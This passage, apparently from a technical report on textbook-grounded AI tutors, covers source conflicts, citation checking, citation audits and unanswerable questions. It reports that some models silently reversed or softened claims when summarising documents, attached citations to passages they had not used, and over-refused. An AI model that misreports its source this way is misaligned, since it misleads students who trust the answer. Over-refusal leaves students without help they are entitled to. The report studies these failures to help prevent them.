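Sun and colleagues tested this more closely, and a later version of their study includes GPT-5.2. They first asked each model the same question in several ways to establish its own answer, then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. Even when GPT-5.2 was explicitly told to answer only from the passage, its own knowledge still affected its answers. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its own answer than when the passage agreed with it.

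They also ran the test in reverse, telling the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. So neither instruction fully separates the two sources. A developer who writes "follow the book unless you know it is wrong" is relying on the model to reject a plausible but wrong passage, which GPT-5.2 did badly even when told to ignore the passage.

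Contradictions made little difference when the task was instead to extract the sentence that answered the question, and some models did slightly better with the implausible passages. A tutor that quotes page 212 before explaining it should therefore be less likely to distort the definition, although the explanation could still be wrong.

Zahraei and colleagues instead wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each of which presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in the claim, with one stating a true or widely accepted view and the other contradicting it. Models had to summarise both. Every aligned model (one trained to be helpful and avoid harm) reported the contradicting claims less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported 66.7% of the contradicting claims faithfully. Within several model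 families, larger models had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which CourseChat runs, and 26.1 for the 70B version.

These figures overstate the problem for a statistics tutor, because many of the documents contained health misinformation or social prejudice, which developers train models not to repeat. When the open models answered questions about the documents, the gap averaged 30.6 points on that material, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on subjective topics such as politics. The 30.6-point gap is more relevant to a course in the history of medicine, where a student may need to know exactly what a discredited treatise claimed.

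Models also differed in what they did instead of reporting the claim. On the sensitive documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim without notice only 1.3% of the time. One version of the open model Tulu 3 70B reversed 46.9% of the claims without notice. A student can see a refusal but has no reason to doubt a reversed claim. Such reversals almost disappeared when the researchers switched to 328 real social-media posts about health, where models mostly softened the wording instead, for example from "confirmed" to "claims". Copying didn't protect every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 45.4 points when asked to reproduce a document's conclusion nearly word for word.

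*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer when the fact in question changes over time or is disputed. A chatbot teaching from an outdated book may therefore follow the book on a theorem but answer from its training on a recent development, without telling the student that it has switched sources.

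### What to do when the book is wrong

The right response depends on how the book is wrong. Many apparent errors are deliberate simplifications. For example, an introductory book may state that students can treat the sample mean as normally distributed if the sample has 30 or more observations. This rule of thumb can fail for very skewed data, but the teacher probably knows that, and the exam will use the rule. The tutor should give the rule as the book does, and add a warning if the student's own data are skewed.

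A chatbot can handle outdated material mostly by giving its date. For example, a 2015 textbook could correctly state that the American Statistical Association had never issued a formal statement on p-values, but the association published one in 2016. A good reply would give the book's account, mention the year of the edition and add that the situation has changed.

An outright error, such as the psychology textbook's faulty definition of significance, is harder to handle. If the tutor repeats the error, it teaches a misconception. If it gives the correct definition without mentioning the change and cites the page anyway, a student who checks the page will find a different definition, and the teacher won't learn of the error. Declining to answer helps neither the student nor the teacher.

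The best reply reports and cites the book's definition, then separately notes that statisticians regard it as a misreading and gives the correct version. The student learns what the course materials state and why to doubt them. Zahraei and colleagues count this kind of open disagreement as faithful to the source. Questions about what to do, rather than what a text claims, are an exception. If a nursing student asks how much of a drug to give and the book's dose is dangerous, the warning should come first.

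A strict prompt can prevent the tutor from adding such a note. Zahraei and colleagues tested an instruction not to add any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". Without this instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction lowered its score on one group of sensitive topics by 26.3 points, because it removed the model's disclaimers along with its corrections.

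A model that is allowed to object may also object to a correct passage. Misreadings of p-values are common enough that a model could reject the accurate definition on page 212 in favor of a wrong one. A student would have trouble judging which is right, so the software should send every objection to the teacher.

Teachers can find many of these conflicts before term begins if the developer asks the model a set of likely questions, first without the book and then with it, and gives them a list of the answers that differ. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) proposes a shorter method, in which a single prompt asks the model for both its own answer and the text's. Two separate runs are more trustworthy, because with a single prompt the model can already see the passage when it gives its "own" answer, and GPT-5.2's drop to 33.7% shows how strongly a plausible passage can influence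 it.

Once the teacher has confirmed an error, the simplest repair is to correct the reference text. The model can then follow the strict rule and still give the student the right answer. The correction should replace the faulty passage or be placed inside it. If it goes into a separate file, the search may return only the old version, or return both and leave the model to reconcile them. When Sun and colleagues gave models two passages that plausibly contradicted each other, GPT-5.2 scored only 59.7 out of 100 for presenting both answers. A correction clearly labelled as one should be easier to handle, but there is little reason to take the risk.

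### Labelling what comes from outside the book

The strict rule also interferes with ordinary teaching. Henkel and colleagues point out that a teacher draws on other knowledge to fit an explanation to the student, and that reading the textbook aloud probably won't help. Suppose a student doesn't understand the phrase "if the null hypothesis is true" because she never learned conditional probability, which the book takes for granted. Under BLADE's rule, the tutor can only rephrase page 212 or decline. It can't teach the missing idea, compare the null hypothesis with the presumption of innocence in a trial, or invent a new example. Read literally, the rule even forbids applying the definition to the student's own p-value of 0.03, because that number isn't in the book. Strict prompts can also make a model decline more often, and *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) warns that this can produce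 misleadingly high groundedness scores.

A developer can instead allow outside material and require a label. The system prompt might read: *Take definitions, formulas and rules from the passages and cite the page. You may apply them to the student's own numbers. You may add an example, an analogy or background that the student needs, but begin it with "Not from your textbook". If you think a passage is wrong, first report what it states, then explain your doubt under the same label.*

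The tutor could then explain p = 0.03 from page 212 and introduce the 1,000 imagined drug trials with "Not from your textbook". The student would get a useful illustration and know which part to look up.

In this method the model writes the label, so it may present something from its training as the book's, especially if the two are similar. Jill Watson's check could partly fix this if the software tested each sentence separately and added the label to any that the passages don't imply. The CourseChat team's classifier gave a hypothetical example the verdict "neutral", which would be the right result here.

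There is little direct evidence for labelled answers. The nearest test is the low-guidance prompt, which educators preferred, but its answers were unlabelled and came from GPT-3.5. Still, the choice can vary by question. Answers about deadlines, grading policies and laboratory safety rules need no analogies, so a strict restriction does little harm there. Explanations of difficult concepts benefit most from outside examples.

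### Answers written in advance

A developer who wants complete control over a chatbot's replies can write them in advance instead of having a model generate them. *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning Computer Science Principles* (Frazier, Damevski and Pollock, 2026) describes a chatbot built this way, Aida, for a US high-school computing course. The researchers defined 69 types of student message, with at least 20 sample phrasings and six prepared replies for each. The software matches a message to a type and returns one of its replies, all based on existing course materials.

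In May 2023, 45 students each used Aida for one research task and either ChatGPT or Google for another. The course's official framework lists excluded topics, such as Big-O notation, which formally describes how an algorithm's running time grows. Frazier and colleagues counted how often each tool showed students excluded material, and scored the paragraphs the students wrote.

| Mean per session | Aida | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Google |
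|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope items | 0 | 1.59 | 2.39 |
| Share of expected points that the student covered | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Share of those points that were accurate | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Minutes on the task | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Aida was certain to score zero because its replies had been written without the excluded topics. ChatGPT had no system prompt or course text, so its score of 1.59 doesn't show how well a strict prompt would have worked. The out-of-scope items weren't necessarily mistakes. Big-O notation, for example, is standard in computer science, but the course doesn't examine it.

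This control made the answers less complete, while the differences in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant. Students also liked Aida much less. On a five-point scale, they rated their willingness to use it again at 2.5, against 4.5 for ChatGPT, and how well it understood them at 2.7, against 4.4. This was partly because of the prepared replies, but Aida was also designed to teach by asking questions, and students complained that it asked too many.

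A language model could now match questions to the fixed replies, which would probably help Aida with unexpected phrasings. A teacher could also limit prepared answers to the few places where exact wording matters. For instance, the software could return the definition on page 212 word for word whenever a student asks what a p-value is, and leave follow-up questions to the model.

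## Requiring citations and checking them

A model generates page numbers token by token, like the rest of its text, so it can cite a page that doesn't exist or one unrelated to the claim. The form of the citation determines which of these mistakes software can catch before the student sees the answer.

### Four forms of citation

The loosest form of citation is a list of sources. OpenAI's file search tool, which answers from uploaded files, comes close. In the documentation's sample response, each citation gives a file name, a file ID and a position in the answer, but no page or quoted passage. Google's equivalent may add a page number. A file name alone is little help in a tutor with one textbook, since every citation would name the same book.

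A page or passage number after each claim is more useful. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, compares citing whole documents, blocks of text and ranges of lines. It recommends blocks for most systems, because whole documents are too vague and line ranges are harder for the model. It also advises having the model write only an ID, such as "block5", and letting the software work out the location. If the software stores a page range with each passage, it can turn the ID into "p. 212". The software should also check that it sent the model a passage with that ID. The guide's sample code tests only whether an ID has the right format, so an invented "block99" would get through.

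The tutor can also quote the sentence it relies on. Software can then search the book for the quotation to catch invented or altered wording, and the student can compare the claim with the evidence without leaving the chat. But quoting makes answers longer, and the tutor occasionally copies a sentence incorrectly.

In the fourth form, software attaches the pointer. Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to a feature of its Claude models, describes the steps. The software first splits each document into sentences, or uses blocks that the developer has prepared. The model marks its citations in a fixed internal format. The software converts each mark into a location (a character range in a text file, a page range in a PDF or a block number) and copies the cited text from the document, so the model can't misquote it. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic guaranteed that every citation would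 contain a valid pointer to the supplied documents.

A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence, and some claims may have no pointer. Anthropic tells developers who extract a list of values to check that each one has a citation, because its citation feature doesn't guarantee one. The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, which excludes many diagrams. It numbers a PDF's pages from 1 and ends each range at the page after the last one cited, so a citation to page 5 arrives as "5 to 6". If the statistics book has 16 pages of front matter, the printed page 212 is page 228 of the file, and the developer has to convert the number.

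| Form | Errors that software can rule out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | A source that doesn't exist | The student can't tell where in the source to look |
| Page or passage number | A page that doesn't exist or that the model never received | A real page that doesn't support the claim |
| Exact quotation | Invented or altered wording | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim, or that leaves out a condition |
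| Pointer attached by software | Invented locations and misquotations | A pointer to the wrong sentence, or a claim with no pointer |

With all four forms, a false claim can have a real citation, so the software also has to compare the claim with the cited passage.

### Splitting the answer into claims

The first step is to decide what counts as one claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares an answer with supplied passages and treats each sentence as one claim. If any part of a sentence lacks support, the whole sentence counts as unsupported. In the documentation's example about *Titanic*, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, even though Winslet did star in the film.

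A tutor's sentences often mix right and wrong in this way. "The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, and 0.03 means that it probably isn't" begins correctly and ends with a misreading. Splitting the sentence into smaller claims lets the software keep the first half, but each claim must make sense alone. For example, the software can't check "It assumes independence" without first replacing "It" with "The p-value calculation".

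Splitting an answer into claims can also lose some of its content. *GANDR* (2026), which checks legal answers one claim at a time, compared its verdicts with those of law-trained annotators. The annotators saw only the claims the software had produced, so the test couldn't detect anything lost in the split. A developer should compare some answers with their lists of claims to check for omissions.

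Some sentences need different treatment. Google Cloud's service skips remarks such as "Here is what I found", which make no claims about the subject. "Your textbook doesn't cover Bayes factors" does make a claim, but there may be no passage to cite. *GANDR* lists such claims of absence as a known difficulty.

### Matching quotations to the book

The software then looks for each quotation in the text of the cited page. It needs to ignore differences that come from the file format, such as hyphens at line ends, curly quotation marks and irregular spacing, but it shouldn't accept differences in wording. A rule that lets 5% of the characters differ would accept a long sentence from which the model had dropped "not".

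A quotation can pass this test and still accompany a false claim. Suppose the tutor writes that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true, then quotes page 212: "the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed". The quotation is exact and the page number is right, but the definition gives the probability of the result, not of the hypothesis. A student could easily miss the difference, because both sentences mention a probability and contain the words "the null hypothesis is true".

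Those five words are also an exact match on their own. The tutor could put quotation marks around them inside the false claim, add "p. 212" and pass the check. The software can prevent this by accepting only complete sentences or definitions, but the longer quotation would still pass.

### Testing whether the passage supports the claim

The next check compares meanings. A second model scores how likely the cited passage is to support the claim, and the software flags claims with low scores.

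Counting shared words doesn't distinguish passages that support a claim from those that contradict it, though it would take less computation. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared scientific claims with passages that people had labelled. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average word overlap was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for contradicting ones. The false claim about p = 0.03 also shares much of its wording with the definition it contradicts.

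The checker also has to read the whole passage. Goo and colleagues moved a 600-character window along each passage in steps of 300 characters and accepted the claim if any window supported it. They warn that reading only a fixed stretch at the start inflates the apparent failure rate severalfold. If the definition is at the bottom of page 212, a checker that stops halfway down will reject a correct citation. However, checking one window at a time may wrongly reject a claim that combines the definition with a condition given much further on, because no single window contains both.

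The developer has to choose the score below which the software flags a claim. Goo and colleagues describe a method that begins with n unsupported claims, labelled by people and sorted from the lowest score to the highest. To catch a share 1 − α of such claims, the developer sets the cut-off at the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 unsupported claims and a target of 90%, k is 181, so the software flags every claim that scores no higher than the 181st.

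This works only if the labelled claims resemble the tutor's real mistakes. When Goo and colleagues set the cut-off using passages that were easy to reject, it caught 37% of harder cases instead of 90%. In these cases, the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim, as page 212 contradicts the false claim about p = 0.03. A cut-off that caught 90% of them would have flagged about 46% of all the citations in the systems' answers. A developer therefore needs examples from the tutor's own answers, and may have to accept many false alarms.

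### Repairing or removing a claim

A flagged claim may be correct but cite the wrong passage. Goo and colleagues' software first runs a keyword search for a better passage among those the model received. If the checker agrees that the new passage supports the claim, the software changes the citation and leaves the sentence alone. The checker is needed because a keyword search can just as easily find a passage that contradicts the claim. In one case, a model had written about attacks that reveal leaks of sensitive information, but cited a passage that mentioned only sensitive training data. The search found another passage that described such an attack. In a test with known answers, the search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time.

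In real answers, most of the claims that truly lacked support weren't supported by any supplied passage, so there was nothing better to cite. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested quotations for medical claims, found far more failures that software could repair. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. A second model then searched the sections Opus had read and found the missing evidence for many of the rest, which raised the share to 85.1%. The quotations had often been too few or poorly chosen. Goo and colleagues' checker read whole passages, so it wouldn't have counted a quotation that stopped too early as a fault. A tutor that displays quotations should therefore try adding another sentence from the page before it drops a claim.

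If nothing supports the claim, Goo and colleagues mark it as unverified and leave it for a person to review. A student waiting for an answer needs something quicker. The software could delete the claim, label it "Not from your textbook", or have the model rewrite it once and then check it again. The label doesn't suit the false claim about p = 0.03, which contradicts the book, so the checker has to distinguish claims the book contradicts from claims it merely doesn't support.

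Deleting a sentence can also do harm. Suppose the checker overlooks the evidence for the sentence on independent observations, and the software removes that sentence. The rest of the answer is supported, but the student with repeated measurements loses the warning. Withholding the whole answer is safer in some ways, but in CourseChat's trial this blocked the answer to a question that the passages covered.

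### Citation precision and recall

Two numbers summarise the results for an answer or a whole test set. Citation precision is the share of cited claims that their passages support. Citation recall is the share of all claims that have a supporting citation. Suppose an answer about p = 0.03 makes five claims:

| Claim | Citation | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. | p. 212 | Yes |
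| With no real effect, a result like this would occur about 3 times in 100. | p. 212 | Yes |
| The calculation assumes that the observations are independent. | p. 212 | Yes |
| There is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. | p. 212 | No |
| Running many tests makes a small p-value more likely. | None | No passage to check |

The answer cites four claims, and the passages support three of them:

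precision = 3 / 4 = 75%

recall = 3 / 5 = 60%

A developer needs to measure both precision and recall. If the tutor cited a page only for the definition and left the other four claims uncited, precision would be 100% and recall 20%. If it instead cited "p. 212" for the last claim as well, recall would stay at 60% but precision would fall to 60%, since the page doesn't mention running many tests.

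Recall also falls when the tutor adds useful material from outside the book. The last claim, for example, is true, and a tutor that labels such additions can leave them out of the count, which raises recall to 75%. But both measures treat all faults alike, so a misreading that could lose the student exam marks counts the same as a correct statement with the wrong page.

Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, its citation feature had higher precision and recall than prompts that ask for citations. Precision and recall can also measure how well a checker finds faulty claims. *GANDR* reports 80.2% precision and 87.5% recall for its checker, but these scores don't measure the quality of the legal answers being checked.

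### What recent audits found

In early tests, citations often failed to support what AI systems wrote, and newer models still make many such errors. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of generated sentences. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

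For their own audit, Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and sent them to ten models with web search. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini check 761,495 citations against them. Of these citations, 30.6% failed this check. The rate was 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 42.3% for GPT-5 and 44.9% for the worst model. In most failures, the page supported no part of the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a failure rate of 13.1%, but because it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure.

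The audit's definition of failure was lenient. The judge placed each citation on a five-level scale, and only the bottom two levels, where the page was merely related to the claim or didn't support it at all, counted as failures. A claim that reversed its source's meaning fell on the middle level and passed, so the false claim about p = 0.03 might have passed. The comparison between companies is also imperfect, because Anthropic and Google return the text linked to each citation, while for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity the researchers took two sentences around each citation marker.

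*OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited citations in answers to biomedical research questions. Most of the cited papers existed, but many didn't support the claims:

| Model | Citations checked | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

The judge models read only each paper's title and abstract, so they would have missed evidence in the body, just as a checker that stops halfway down a cited page would miss evidence further down. This probably makes the citations look worse than they were.

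The audit by Goo and colleagues is a closer match for a tutor, which receives a fixed set of passages and doesn't have to choose sources from the web. They gave four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families fixed passages from research papers, then ran five checkers on the same answers. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. In a separate test against human labels, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of supported claims, so much of its 18% was probably false alarms. The most lenient checker accepted about half of unsupported claims, so 3% is probably too low. Two published rates therefore can't be meaningfully compared without knowing which checker produced each and how much of the source it read.

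These audits don't give an error rate for textbook tutors. One book on a standard subject should be easier to cite accurately than the web or the research literature, but CourseChat's small audit also found replies that lacked full support.

### Whether the model used the passage it cites

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model used that passage to produce the claim. A model that learned the definition of a p-value in training could write it from memory and add "p. 212", which would be correct but unfaithful. A model could also work from page 212 but misread it, which would make the citation faithful but incorrect.

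A student checking one sentence needs only correctness. Developers also have reason to care about faithfulness, because it affects what the tutor does when the reference text and the model's training disagree. If the tutor fills in the usual 0.05 cut-off from memory and cites the course notes anyway, its citations will look correct until a teacher uploads notes with a different cut-off.

Comparing an answer with the book can't show where the model got the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the cause of citations inside Llama 3.1 8B, the model that CourseChat runs. They gave it short factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, each with a one-sentence document. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that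 contained the answer and once with a similar sentence stating an unrelated fact.

They then used a technique called activation patching. An activation is one of the intermediate values that a model computes on the way to its next token. Van Dort and Heuss copied activations at a chosen point from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. Their measure started from D, the model's raw score for an opening square bracket minus its raw score for a full stop:

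effect = (D_patched − D_unrelated) / (D_relevant − D_unrelated)

The labels on D show which run it comes from. An effect of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the citation, and 0 means they made no difference.

Many parts of the model affected whether it gave a citation, and damage to any of several could prevent one. The match between names in the document and the question played a large role. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the result affected the activation at "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, swapping the activation at that name between them could restore or remove the citation. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They suggest that whether the model gives a citation may depend on a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

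They could also change how the model cited. Strengthening the relevant parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations. Reducing the parts that citations depended on to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 spurious citations but slightly lowered accuracy. Results were much weaker on questions that needed several documents, where the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

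The study covers one small model from 2024 and short factual questions, mostly with a single document. It didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so it couldn't directly test whether answering and citing are separate processes. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that separation as an established finding, which overstates the evidence. The choice of documents may also exaggerate the role of names. The unrelated facts were random and presumably about other subjects, so the model could reliably identify relevant documents by matching names. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital.

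Such cases are common in textbooks, where dozens of pages may mention p-values without defining them. If larger models also rely on matching names, a tutor will sometimes cite one of those pages for a definition it wrote from memory, and the support check will have to catch the error.

A developer who can't examine a model's activations can get a rough measure of faithfulness by editing a test copy of the book, for example by changing the cut-off for significance from 0.05 to 0.01. If the tutor still answers 0.05 and cites the edited page, the number probably came from its training. If it answers 0.01, it very likely used the passage, at least for that question.

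## Deciding whether the text answers the question

Suppose a student asks the statistics tutor, "What is a Bayes factor?" The book doesn't cover Bayes factors, but the search still returns the passages closest to the question. Page 212 may well be among them, since it deals with evidence about a hypothesis. The tutor has to detect that none of these passages contains the answer.

### Missed refusals and over-refusals

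If the tutor explains Bayes factors anyway, whether from the model's own knowledge or by reading too much into page 212, it has answered a question it should have declined, which is called a missed refusal. The opposite error is an over-refusal, where the tutor declines a question that the book does answer, for example by telling another student that the book doesn't explain p-values.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because answerable and unanswerable questions can look alike. The answer to "Could my result just be a fluke?" is on page 212 but shares few words with the question. The question about Bayes factors sounds as if it belongs in the book, but the book doesn't answer it. If the developer requires a closer match between question and text, the tutor will decline more questions of both kinds. After the developers of the Zanzibar medical assistant changed its prompt to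 stop it from deflecting questions, it declined less often but added more unsupported material.

Better search can reduce both errors at once. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared several search methods on 51 questions about a document, five of which had no answer in it. With embedding search, the system answered four of those five and declined 11 of the 46 answerable questions. A simple baseline named after grep, a standard text-search command, declined all five and attempted all 46, although some of its answers were wrong. Five unanswerable questions are too few to rank the methods, but the embedding results show that the same tutor can be both too willing to answer and too quick to decline.

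Search failures cause some over-refusals, as in CourseChat. *MuninAI* (2026) describes the same problem in a research assistant. When the top five results didn't include the relevant document, the model treated the information as unavailable. When given no documents at all, it answered some of the same questions correctly from its own knowledge. Changing the refusal rule can't fix this in a grounded tutor, because the model still wouldn't have the page it needs.

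Evaluators also need to define a refusal. The judge model in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it states that the chatbot can't answer from the context or that the chatbot's knowledge is limited. By that standard, "Your book doesn't cover Bayes factors, but they compare two hypotheses" might count as a refusal, even though it answers the question.

### Leaving the decision to the answering model

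The simplest method is to use a strict system prompt. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a "guarded" prompt that instructs the model to reply "I don't know" if the answer isn't in the context. This needs no extra software, and because the model reads the full passages, it can detect that page 212 never mentions Bayes factors.

However, the model may be able to explain a Bayes factor without the text. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes a test in which three models received five irrelevant documents with each question. When a model did not detect that the documents were insufficient, it answered from what it had learned in training, sometimes correctly. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a controlled study of small models, found that prompting them to abstain fails when the context is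 misleading.

More warnings may not help. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026), a paper about an assistant for brain-wave recordings, suggests that extra scientific restrictions in the supplied text can lead a model to refuse too often, though it offers this as only one possible explanation for its results. An instruction also has no adjustable setting, so a developer who wants slightly fewer refusals has to reword the prompt and test it again.

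### Setting a minimum search score

A developer can adjust a minimum search score like CourseChat's. *Cosine similarity filtering for reliable RAG pipelines* (Song, Mehr and Sharifzadeh, 2025) proposes a similar filter for tutors built on textbooks. A minimum score can also be combined with an instruction, and *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg et al., 2025) used both to reject unanswerable questions.

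A high similarity score shows that a passage is close to the question in topic or wording, but not that it contains the answer. Suppose a student asks what cut-off the course uses for significance, and a paragraph in the book explains significance and ends by giving the cut-off as 0.05. Deleting that number would remove the answer but probably barely change the paragraph's vector, since the topic and nearly all the words would stay the same. Embedding search also encodes the question and the passage separately, so it never checks the passage's text against the question.

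*GuidedRAG* (2026) measured the overlap using 540 questions about concepts absent from the source material and a control set of answerable questions. At a cut-off of 0.83, the search methods kept most of the passages found for the answerable questions, but also 19–28% of those found for the unanswerable ones. One such passage can be enough to make the model answer wrongly. If a tutor retrieved five passages per question and each had an independent 19–28% chance of passing, 65–81% of unanswerable questions would keep at least one. The real share is probably lower, because scores for the same question tend to be high or low together, but it can't be below 19–28%.

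Raising the cut-off would remove more of these passages, but also more of the useful ones. A developer also cannot simply copy 0.83 from another system, because the distribution of scores varies between embedding models.

The software can instead compare the student's question with example questions. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) describes a filter that uses sets of valid and invalid example questions and rejects any query that isn't similar enough to the valid set. A teacher could supply past student questions as examples. This method still requires a cut-off, though, and the question about Bayes factors would closely resemble valid questions about p-values. Minimum scores are most useful for rejecting requests that clearly have nothing to do with the course, such as a question about football results.

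### Checking for sufficient context

A more direct method is to have a model read the question and the passages and judge whether they contain an answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave this property its name and a definition. For a question Q and supplied text C:

(Q, C) has sufficient context if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C

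The definition requires only that such an answer exists, so software can check for one while a student is waiting, without knowing the correct answer. "Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born, but it doesn't have to be true. The psychology textbook's faulty definition of significance would therefore count as sufficient context, so the check wouldn't protect the student from it.

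The passages must also supply every fact the reasoning needs. A model may combine facts from several passages, but it may not add a missing one. If the text is ambiguous, it must also show which meaning applies. For example, if the course uses a cut-off of 0.05 in most chapters and 0.01 in the chapter on genetics, passages that give both numbers are sufficient only if they also show which one applies to the student's question.

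Joren and colleagues' prompt has the checking model first list the smaller questions it would need to answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic. The model then answers each one and gives a verdict of 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. For "Is p = 0.03 significant in this course?", the steps would be to find the course's cut-off and compare 0.03 with it. If the passages define a p-value but give no cut-off, the first step fails and the verdict should be 0.

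People labelled 115 difficult cases by hand, many of which contained closely related text without an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with 93.0% of the labels, which means it got about eight cases wrong. Without the example, it agreed with 87.0%. FLAMe, a smaller model that needs less computation, reached 87.8%. It read the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepted the whole if any single piece was sufficient, so it could miss an answer spread across two pieces. (Anyone who reuses the published FLAMe prompt should first correct its label definitions, which are the wrong way round.)

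Later tests were less favourable. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) ran the same kind of check with GPT-4o on eleven sets of questions, and the model's accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. It had particular trouble with long chains of facts and with questions that required inference. They also found that a model can give conflicting verdicts on the same text. In one example, the question was how much Metallica earned from their tour, and according to the passage, their 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run the model judged the passage sufficient, but in another it judged it insufficient because some of the money might have come from elsewhere.

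Jain and Garimella instead ask what information is missing from the text. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers five times, and the software picks the answer most similar to the others. GPT-4o then looks for the supposedly missing information in the text. If GPT-4o finds it, the method classes the text as sufficient. This raised accuracy from 64% to 79% on questions about BBC news articles and from 59% to 72% on the hardest set of multi-step questions. Knowing what is missing could also guide a second search or help the tutor explain its refusal.

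Results got worse on two of the eleven sets because their labels followed a stricter standard. For instance, one passage listed the companies that operate trains in Victoria, Australia, and the question was who owns the rail lines. The method inferred that the operators own them, but the benchmark's label was "insufficient". After Jain and Garimella told the verifying model to reject inferences, accuracy on that set rose from 58% to 90%. They made this change after examining the errors, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

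A tutor needs both a lenient and a strict standard. The developer could use a lenient check for explanations and calculations, where a student needs the tutor to make inferences, such as that 0.03 is below a cut-off of 0.05. A check that rejected this step would make the tutor refuse many questions it should answer. Deadlines and course rules could get a strict check, so that the tutor answers a question about an exam date only if the text states the date.

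### Adding the model's confidence

For general question answering, Joren and colleagues advise against having the software decline every question that fails the check, because leading models in 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. They think most of these answers came from the models' training. Jain and Garimella's results fit this, since GPT-4o could answer more than half of the questions in two common test sets without any passages. Other correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or combined partial information from the passages with what the model had learned in training. The check itself was also sometimes wrong.

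For a grounded tutor, most of these correct answers break the first rule. Joren and colleagues count them as successes, while *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* counts them as hallucinations. The choice makes a large difference on the 115 hand-labelled cases, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 didn't:

| Model (all from 2024) | Declined despite sufficient context | Correct despite insufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context |
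|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% |

GPT-4o's error rate on cases where the passages are insufficient is 15.4% if only wrong answers count as errors. The rate rises to 38.5% if the model may answer only from the passages, because its correct answers then count as missed refusals too.

Joren and colleagues' own rule combines the check with the model's confidence in its answer. One way to measure confidence is to have the model give its two most likely answers with a probability for each. Another is to draw 20 answers and ask the model repeatedly whether the answer is correct. That takes many more calls, so they used it only with open models. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then combines the two signals into one score:

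score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient))

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the method learns the weights a, b and c from earlier questions whose answers people or software have already marked. The tutor declines if the score falls below a cut-off. To see how this works, take the invented weights a = −2, b = 3 and c = 1.5, and a cut-off of 0.7:

| Confidence | Sufficient context? | Score | Decision |
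|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.90 | Answer |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.73 | Answer |
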